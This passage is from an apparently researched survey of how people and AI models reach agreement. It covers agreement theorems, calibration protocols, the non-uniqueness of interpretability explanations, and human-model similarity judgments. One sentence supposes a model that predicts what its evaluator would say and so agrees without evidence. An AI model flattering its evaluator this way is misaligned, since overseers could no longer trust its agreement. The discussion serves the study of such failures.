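The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. Let a be Alice's estimate when she announces it, and b Bob's estimate once he has heard it. Bob now knows a as well as his own evidence. Across all the states in which Alice would announce a given number, Bob's new estimates must therefore average out to that number. It follows that

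mean(b²) − mean(a²) = mean((b − a)²),

where each mean is over all possible states, weighted by the prior. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². Each message therefore raises the mean square by more than δε². But the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square can't exceed 1, and there can't be more than 1/(δε²) such messages.

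The agents don't need to send exact numbers either. Aaronson shows that a bound of the same form, with a larger constant, holds if they only say whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an outsider listening to them would estimate. He also gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he accepts isn't practical.

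The theorem's setting is very unlike most human arguments. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, which few people expect when they enter an argument.

The bound concerns only whether the agents agree with each other. If each knows n bits of information, and the quantity is a randomly chosen function of everything they know, they would have to exchange roughly n bits to estimate it to within 1/10, but they can agree long before that. The probability 1 − δ comes from their own prior, so if the prior is badly wrong, they may fail to agree much more often than they expect.

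### Starting without a common prior

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors.

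Aaronson describes a defence of the common prior that he credits to Cowen and Hanson. If two people seem to have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in evidence. The argument is harder to defend when the difference is traced back to their genes, and it seems weaker still for a person and a neural network, which have no common starting point.

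Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption, on the grounds that AI systems can't be expected to share a prior with every person on every task, and that even two people are unlikely to. He considers N agents who must agree on M tasks, each with at most D possible states. The agents count as agreeing when their estimates are within ε, each calculated from its own prior. He proves that the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

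MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one task, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term arises because the agents start without a common prior. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, D is over a billion. Doubling the number of agents, N, multiplies the other term by 128.

That formula is only an upper limit, but Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that no protocol can avoid the slowdown in general once the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns. These are worst-case results, and a person and a model that already agree about most of the 30 facts might need far fewer messages. Still, Aaronson's bound depends heavily on the common prior.

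### Replacing rationality with a track record

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, take an approach that needs no prior. Their main example is a doctor working with a model that predicts patient outcomes. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day a new patient arrives, and the model and the doctor take turns giving predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other. They then learn the patient's outcome.

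Collina and colleagues require both sides to be *conversation-calibrated* rather than fully rational. Consider all the days on which the doctor predicted 40% and the model then predicted 70%. The model is calibrated on those days if the outcome occurs on 70% of them. Conversation calibration requires this for every such pair of predictions at every round, and the doctor must meet the matching condition. A rational agent with a correct prior would meet it automatically, but the condition is much weaker than rationality because it depends only on an agent's current prediction and the one just before it, not on the rest of the conversation.

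If both sides are conversation-calibrated over enough days, they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of those days, which matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either side's first ones, and longer conversations reduce the error more. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to.

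In another version, each side names the treatment it thinks best instead of giving numbers, and they agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. Agreement takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are. The results also extend to larger groups, in which each member speaks no more often than in a two-party conversation.

A doctor can meet the calibration condition without contributing anything. Suppose the model's opening predictions are calibrated and the doctor repeats them. The doctor's predictions are then calibrated too, and the two agree immediately, but nothing the doctor noticed about the patient affects the result. The guarantee of improved accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it compares the final prediction with the doctor's first one, which the doctor gives after hearing the model's.

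### Two coins

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own. Someone asks them how likely the coins are to match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Their posteriors are equal and are common knowledge before anyone speaks, so the theorem holds, but repeating "1/2" would reveal nothing about either coin. If Alice instead said "mine is heads", Bob would know whether the coins match.

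Alice and Bob agree on an answer but not on the reason for it. If asked to explain, Alice would say that her coin is heads and that she can't see Bob's, and Bob would say what his coin shows and that he can't see hers. Each explanation contains the information the other person is missing. This is one argument for having each side respond to the other's explanations as well as its predictions.

Calibration doesn't help here. If Alice and Bob repeat the game every day, the coins match on half the days, so both are perfectly conversation-calibrated, yet neither ever learns what the other saw.

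A review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives a similar example with two dice, where both agents say 1/6. It also explains Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are slightly loaded, with a different probability for each face between 16.4% and 17.0%, each agent's announcement reveals which number they rolled. An agent who rolls a six, for instance, announces "17.0%".

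That is only limited reassurance, because it depends on agents announcing exact probabilities and listeners noticing tiny differences. In the loaded dice example, the two agents' initial probabilities are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. If they only want to agree to within one point, they already do and have no reason to speak.

The review also gives an example in which two people begin in agreement and still have something to learn from each other. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When they share this number, they move to about 94%. If they also said which toss they had seen, they would stay at 90% for the same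 toss and move to about 99% for different tosses. Similarly, agreement between a doctor and a model about a patient is much weaker evidence if both relied on the same scan.

### When agreement implies accuracy

In the two-coin game, each person's evidence is useless alone but decisive when combined with the other's. Economists call such evidence *complements*. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Alice's and Bob's tosses of the coin of unknown bias are substitutes, because the second toss adds less information about the bias than the first.

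*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) proves that if the agents' evidence satisfies a particular version of this condition, they are close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their evidence whenever they nearly agree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that the result holds for several ways of measuring agreement and accuracy, including squared distance.

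The substitutes condition must be strong, as another coin example shows. Alice and Bob see the same coin toss, and each also sees a private bit (0 or 1). If the coin lands heads, their bits match 90% of the time. If it lands tails, their bits differ 90% of the time. Each estimates the probability that the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they agree immediately, but they could be certain if they shared their bits. Their evidence still counts as substitutes in a weak sense, because most of its value comes from the coin they both see. Given the coin, their remaining evidence is complementary, as in the two-coin game. For agreement to guarantee accuracy, the evidence must still be substitutable after the conversation has revealed part of it.

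*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses a more practical condition called *weak learning*. It requires that whenever a predictor with both agents' information would do better on a group of cases than one that always gives the same answer, at least one agent could also do somewhat better using only its own information. If this holds, and neither agent can use its own information to improve their agreed predictions, those predictions are nearly as accurate as the best ones available from both agents' information together. The two-coin game doesn't meet this condition, because seeing one coin doesn't help at all.

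These conditions are plausible when a person and a model have different but overlapping evidence about the same thing, such as two noisy tests for an illness. The natural latents in the previous section are the extreme case, since either set of observations is enough to determine them. The conditions are much less plausible when the person knows something that changes the meaning of what the model knows. For example, a drug might be safe unless the patient has a particular allergy, and the model might know about the prescription while only the doctor knows about the allergy.

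### Agreeing on a decision

Two agents who only need to make a good decision, and may not care whether their probabilities are accurate, can also agree on a poor one. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a larger version of the two-coin game. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a random digit from 0 to 9 and must give the last digit of the sum. They win a prize if they are right, and the prize is very slightly larger if the right answer is 0. Each of them considers all ten answers equally likely, so both recommend 0 because of the larger prize. They will never change their minds, and they win one time in ten. If they told each other their digits, they would win every time.

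Bedaywi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the expected reward from *lasting agreement*, the point after which announcing recommendations can never change anyone's mind. If rewards are never negative, two agents in lasting agreement get at least a fraction 2^(−k/2) of the expected reward that the best k-bit conversation would achieve. That fraction is half for a two-bit conversation but only about 3% for a ten-bit one. The guarantee gets weaker as more agents share the information.

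Lasting agreement can also take a very long time to reach. In another game, Alice and Bob each have a number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers are either equal or next to each other, and in each round both agents say which they think is more likely. The probabilities favor "different" unless an agent's number is at one end of the range. If both have 400, both say "different" in the first round, which rules out only 1 and 1,000. The second round rules out 2 and 999, and so on. They agree on the wrong answer for 399 rounds, and in the 400th both say "same". They could have found the right answer immediately by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

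The same researchers give an efficient method for finding better messages. Each agent reports which of a limited number of groups its observation belongs to, and the method chooses these groups for their relevance to the decision. The number of bits exchanged doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, though it can be exponential in the length of the shortest good conversation. The agents still need to know the joint distribution of their observations, which is a kind of common prior.

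### Whether a person and a model could meet the conditions

A person and an AI system are unlikely to satisfy Aumann's original conditions. They would need a common prior over states that both can describe, so they would already have to share an ontology. Aaronson points out that a common prior even includes common probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence. If a person misunderstands what the husky classifier's label "wolf" means, Aumann's assumptions do not hold, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that talking would correct the mistake.

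Each agent must also know what the other would say in every possible state. Otherwise Bob couldn't have inferred anything when Alice repeated "1/3". A doctor who hears a model change its prediction from 60% to 70% would have to work out which findings could have caused the change. The LessWrong review argues that ordinary people are likely to get stuck trying to infer what someone must have seen to reach a given number, and concludes that people need to share their actual observations and analysis.

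The agents must also be honest. A model that predicts what its evaluator would say, like the evaluation simulators in the previous section, might agree with a person quickly, but its agreement would not be evidence that the person was right.

The conditions set by Collina and colleagues are more realistic. An algorithm can ensure that the model meets those that apply to it, and records of past cases can show whether a doctor's predictions are calibrated. Their approach is therefore best suited to frequent decisions with outcomes that soon become known, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within a month. It is much less useful for a rare disease or a question that people will face only once.

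## Comparing explanations: whether there is one to agree on

Agents who exchange only probabilities can agree for different reasons, so it seems natural to have them compare explanations as well. Comparing explanations works best if each output has one correct explanation for them to agree on. Experiments on neural networks suggest that an output often has several correct explanations, at least by the standards researchers currently use.

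### One network, two readings

Suppose a network takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function *exclusive or*, or XOR. It can be built from simpler steps in at least two ways:

- *Not both*: (A or B) and not (A and B).
- *Either alone*: (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses. In this hypothetical network, the answer depends on two neurons, u and v, and is "yes" when u is greater than v.

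| A | B | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

Alice notices that u is at least 1 exactly when A or B is 1, and that v is 2 only when both are. She concludes that the network computes the not-both formula. Bob notices that u is 2 only when A alone is 1, and that v is 0 only when B alone is 1. He concludes that it computes the either-alone formula. Both describe the activations correctly for all four inputs. They differ only in the threshold they use to separate "on" from "off".

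They can test their readings by setting the neurons by hand to combinations that no input produces. If they set both neurons to 1, Alice's reading predicts "yes" and Bob's predicts "no". If they set both to 0, or both to 2, Bob's reading predicts "yes" and Alice's predicts "no". The network answers "no" in all three cases, because u isn't greater than v. So each reading is sometimes wrong, and the best description is that the network compares two numbers. But if Alice and Bob care only about inputs the network will actually receive, both readings are perfect.

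### Attribution methods

Analysts of larger models often use *attribution methods*, which score how much each input feature mattered to a prediction. LIME, the tool that exposed the husky classifier, is one of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Interviewees counted two methods as disagreeing if they had different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs.

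Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news stories and images. One of their measures, *rank agreement*, is the share of the top features that two methods put in the same position. For the top 11 words in news stories, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

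Some of the higher scores mean little. The data on defendants had only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three.

In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of their responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they often gave reasons unrelated to the prediction, such as how recent or rigorous a method's paper was. Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which for the husky classifier would have meant preferring "snout and ears" to "snow". Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

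Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 2 points for each year in their current job and 1 point for each year at their current address. One applicant has been in her job for 3 years and at her address for 10. The averages are 7 and 9 years.

| Question about her score | Job | Address |
|---|---|---|
| How much would one more year add? | +2 | +1 |
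| How much do her years add, compared with zero years? | +6 | +10 |
| How much do her years add, compared with the average applicant's? | −8 | +1 |

Her job matters more than her address in the top and bottom rows but less in the middle row, and the sign for her job also changes between rows. All three rows are faithful to a model that anyone can understand completely.

This seems to account for much of what Krishna and colleagues found using the data about defendants. The Gradient method answers the question in the top row, and SmoothGrad averages Gradient's results over slightly altered inputs. These two methods agreed consistently. So did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which would both give the middle row on the lender's model if zero were the starting point. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second.

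*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share choices such as the starting point. If they compute different quantities, we should not expect them to agree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly accepts this, but replies that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable must then say which method produced them.

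Disagreement between explanations can also reveal a real difference between two models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. LIME uses only a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, so apart from sampling noise, two models can get different explanations only if their outputs differ on some of those copies. Similarly, the person and the husky classifier agreed on six snowy photographs but would have disagreed on a seventh.

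### Counting explanations in small networks

*Mechanistic interpretability* aims to describe the algorithm a network runs, which is more ambitious than scoring its inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own standards identify a single algorithm. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

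Researchers often begin by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off between "on" and "off", as Alice and Bob did. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 536 each.

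Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test a match with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, copy some of its activations into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried to match two formulas for XOR to neurons in the same network, and found 159 matches that passed every such test. Both formulas had matches that passed, so interventions like the ones that exposed Alice's and Bob's mistakes don't always leave only one explanation.

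As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula twice if it fits two different sets of neurons. They also list all 24 readings of one circuit, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs. The four readings that share each set differ only in what they imply for combinations of values that never occur. In the same network, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR and only four passed the interchange tests, so the tests narrowed down the algorithm considerably, though not to one.

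### Language models

Researchers can exhaustively test a small group of neurons, although nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. In one demonstration, the interpretability company Goodfire disabled 18 neurons in a language model, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could also produce it, using three smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons.

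The riddles had two steps, such as working out that the film's main character is Simba and then naming his enemy. For each riddle, Yavuz took activations from a run in which the model answered only the first step, and copied them into 12 selected neurons. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying activations into 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Two analysts could therefore identify completely different sets of neurons as enough to change the answer, and both would be right. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz describes that finding as exploratory. He identified the subsets from the model's scores for the two answers and didn't check them by having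 the model write out its reply.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that when several pathways can each produce the answer, which components researchers find depends on the test they choose. If they corrupt one pathway, the others compensate and the corrupted one appears unimportant. If they corrupt the whole run and then restore that pathway, the answer returns and the pathway appears crucial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices, all defensible, and found that the evidence about circuits didn't hold up when these choices changed and that the circuits weren't functionally interchangeable.

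### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits a model's activations into simpler parts, called *features*. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each pattern of activations from a few of them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognizable concept. If a model had one true set of features, autoencoders trained on the same activations should find it regardless of their *random seed*, which determines their initial weights.

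Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

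Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. People could still make sense of many of these unmatched features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

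The amount of overlap depends on the autoencoder's design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work of this kind used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. They also found more overlap in autoencoders built that way.

A later reply suggests that the features that vary are less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect.

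Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs tended to lie in the same region of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could map a town using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and either could convert the other's measurements exactly. To the extent that features differ in this way, two analysts could still translate between their dictionaries.

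*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to design autoencoders with a unique solution. Existing theorems guarantee uniqueness under certain conditions, such as no two features in the dictionary being too similar, but researchers know little about whether ordinary autoencoders meet them. Even a guarantee would show only that one dictionary satisfies the conditions best, so researchers would still need evidence that the model uses that dictionary.

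### Adding criteria

One response is to add requirements for explanations until only one qualifies. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes preferring explanations with shorter descriptions. But length depends on which steps count as basic. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one step, the not-both formula takes four steps and the either-alone formula takes five. For an agent whose only basic steps are "or" and "X and not Y", the not-both formula still takes four steps, but the either-alone formula takes only three. Two agents with different ontologies could therefore each be right that their own explanation is simpler.

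*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which simplicity favours the wrong explanations. A network copies its input into two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing either neuron alone reproduces this behaviour, and so does a circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both neurons and leaves a tie between the other two. But if the input is 0 and a researcher intervenes by setting either neuron to 1, the output becomes 1, and only the circuit with both neurons predicts this whichever neuron is set.

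Causal tests are therefore the more promising criterion, but their results also depend on the choice of intervention. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. When he replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons mattered to the answer, but he found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

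Interchange interventions also require a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states that a network implements an algorithm only relative to such a mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that nearly any network, even one that can't do the task, can match any algorithm if researchers allow complicated enough mappings. To make the test informative, researchers have to restrict the mappings, for example to linear ones, which means assuming something about how networks store information.

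A third criterion is stability, which means keeping only findings that recur across seeds, methods and small changes to the analysis. This would remove many chance findings, but a method's results can also be stable because they don't depend on the model. When Kim and her collaborators randomized a network's weights, some saliency methods, though not all, still produced nearly the same maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results against randomized networks for this reason. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than chance at detecting whether a film review was positive, but not significantly better than probes on randomized copies of the model.

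Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, look for a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the variants' representations can be used to tell which network they came from.

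To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. These results are encouraging, but using the method on a trained network first requires identifying the parts that don't affect the task. That usually means finding a circuit, which brings back some of the ambiguity.

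On this view, Alice and Bob should keep testing, since at most one of their formulas is the network's algorithm. If several explanations pass every available test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed position, that having several explanations doesn't matter if each one lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

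### Training models so that methods agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for engineers to control how much explanation methods disagree. During training, they reward a model for agreement between methods as well as for accurate predictions, and they choose how much weight to give each.

Agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness. Two methods that listed features in alphabetical order would always agree without explaining any model. The training also changes the model, so it can't show which explanation of the original was right. In the lender's example, an engineer could make job rank above address in all three rows by removing address from the model. The explanations would then be faithful to the changed model, but that model might be worse at predicting who repays.

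Changing the model may still be worthwhile. Alice and Bob could ask an engineer to retrain their network so that u and v each take only two values. They would then have only one place to draw the line between "on" and "off", and could agree on a faithful reading of the new network. This is a good option for a developer who can choose which model to deploy, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to understand a diagnosis the existing model has made.

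### Sharing the question first

Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen have argued that "why" questions usually have an unstated contrast. Someone who asks why the lender refused an applicant may want to know why it refused her rather than an average applicant, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. An explanation that answers one of these *contrastive* questions may not answer the other.

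Some disagreements disappear once both sides settle what they are comparing with. Suppose one analyst says that the applicant's three years in her job raised her score and another says that they lowered it. Both are right, because the first is comparing three years with none and the second with the average of seven. They can resolve the disagreement without finding out anything more about the model.

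*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes this idea. It defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the form it may take, and how to measure its errors. People with different purposes can reasonably choose differently. Once these choices are fixed, which explanation is best is a matter of fact, though two or more may tie.

Asking a narrower question doesn't help break ties between explanations, because fewer questions rule out fewer explanations. For example, someone might ask why the XOR network says "yes" when only A is 1 but "no" when both inputs are 1. Alice answers that the inputs aren't both 1, and Bob answers that A is 1 alone. Since A is 1 in both cases, both answers mean that B is 0, so Alice and Bob agree about the inputs but still disagree about the steps in between. Their disagreement shows up only when someone also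 asks what the network would do if both neurons were set to 1.

The contrastive view therefore explains disagreement between attribution methods much better than it explains the results for small networks. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour they wanted to explain and the standards for explaining it, and still found many conflicting explanations.

Sharing a question can also be difficult when one of the agents is a machine. Suppose a doctor asks why a model diagnosed pneumonia rather than bronchitis, and the model's explanation lists fever. This might faithfully explain why it diagnosed pneumonia rather than nothing, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question, because both illnesses can cause a fever. The explanation has to compare the two illnesses, and if the model learned only to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs, it may have no concept of bronchitis. The doctor and the model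 would then need more concepts in common before they could share the question.

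## Comparing what humans and models treat as similar

A doctor and a model need some concepts in common before they can work on the same question. Researchers can estimate how much two agents have in common, without translating their concepts, by checking whether they treat the same things as similar and different. The extent of this agreement is called *representational alignment*. A common way to measure it is *representational similarity analysis*, which comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with people's judgments or with a model.

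### Distances between four photographs

Nobody can compare a person's judgments with a network's activations number by number, because they are different kinds of quantity. But both can be the basis for a table of how different each pair of items is, and researchers can compare the tables. The analysis has three steps:

1. Ask people how different the two items in each pair are.
2. Run the same items through the model, record its activations, and calculate the distance between the two patterns for each pair.
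3. Correlate the two sets of numbers, counting each pair once.

In this example with invented numbers, a wolf and a husky are each photographed on snow and on grass. A person rates each pair of photographs from 0 (identical) to 10 (completely different). The snow classifier has two units. One is 4 for snow and 0 for grass, and the other is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky. In a retrained classifier, the background makes a difference of only 1 and the animal a difference of 4. In both classifiers, the distance between two photographs is the straight-line distance between their activations.

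| Pair | Person | Snow classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, wolf on grass | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Husky on snow, husky on grass | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Wolf on snow, husky on snow | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wolf on grass, husky on grass | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Husky on snow, wolf on grass | 6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The person's ratings have a correlation of −0.08 with the snow classifier's distances and 0.93 with the retrained classifier's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second correlation is below 1 because the person thinks that changing the background as well as the animal makes a big difference, but it hardly affects the classifier's distances.

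People use rating scales differently, so many researchers show three items and ask which is the odd one out. Given the wolf on snow, the husky on snow and the wolf on grass, the person would pick the husky and the snow classifier would pick the wolf on grass. The similarity of two items is how often people pick the third item as the odd one out, averaged over all possible third items.

### Asking about 1,854 objects

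The number of possible triplets grows quickly with the number of objects, from 17,296 for 48 objects to 1.06 billion for 1,854. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 4.7 million triplets, or 0.44% of the total, drawn from 1,854 everyday objects. An earlier study had collected 12,340 people's answers to these triplets. Du and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using photographs.

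To fill in the missing triplets, they assumed that each object has a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions, such as "animal-related", and that objects with high weights on the same dimensions seem similar. They fitted the weights to each agent's choices and kept 66 dimensions for each. The human dimensions predicted 64% of people's choices on new triplets, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people's answers to the same triplet vary, no method could have predicted more than about 67%.

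For Gemini, 42 of the 66 dimensions correlated strongly with a human one, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Neither model shared certain human dimensions, including "red", "white", "black" and "tubular". The models had separate dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats, which people seemed to include in broader ones such as food. People know these narrower concepts too, so they and the models have many of the same concepts but rely on different ones when they judge similarity. In one triplet, people apparently chose by colour and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective.

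ChatGPT was given only brief descriptions, so its lack of colour dimensions isn't surprising. Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found a similar pattern in ratings of 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on matters such as emotion but less well on the senses and movement, and GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and this version of Gemini, so the gap may be smaller now.

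Du and colleagues also found that a model's similarity table depends on how researchers obtain it. For 48 of the objects, they compared the choices that two open models made with the distances between the same models' activations:

| Model | Choices against people's | Activations against people's | Choices against activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (pictures) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

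Qwen2-VL's choices resembled people's choices much more than they resembled its own activations. This is probably because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, while its answers also depend on the rest of the model. A low score for one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole model sorts objects differently from people. Asking the model is also an imperfect test, because it may have learned from text how people answer such questions.

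One way to address that worry is to look for more specific similarities than an overall score can show. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to judge the similarity of pairs of natural objects, and worked out which dimensions would account for the answers. These closely matched the main dimensions of human perception for the same objects.

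### Training vision models on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked whether vision models differ from people more on some kinds of comparison than on others. They collected odd-one-out judgments for three kinds of triplet. In *coarse* triplets, the three pictures come from broadly different categories. In *fine* triplets, they come from the same category. *Class-boundary* triplets test whether someone can tell which picture is from a different category than the other two.

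They then tried to make the models more like people. They first adjusted one large vision model's representations so that the distances between them predicted people's choices on the same collection of objects that Du and colleagues used. This "teacher" matched 62% of human choices, against a ceiling of 67%. They used it to generate a much larger set of judgments about other photographs, then trained several vision models to reproduce those judgments.

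| Kind of triplet | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class-boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the weakest model did little better than chance on coarse triplets. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two larger models that handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models did before the extra training, and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

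The researchers compared each answer with the most common human choice, and an individual often disagrees with the majority, so a model could score above the human figure without being more humanlike than a person. The retrained models also tended to be less certain about the triplets that people took longer to answer, with correlations of about 0.5 for coarse triplets, compared with less than 0.2 before retraining.

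The training also improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they classified new images after seeing one example of each class. These results suggest that the networks could learn how humans arrange broad categories, but that standard training hadn't taught them to.

### Categories and their typical members

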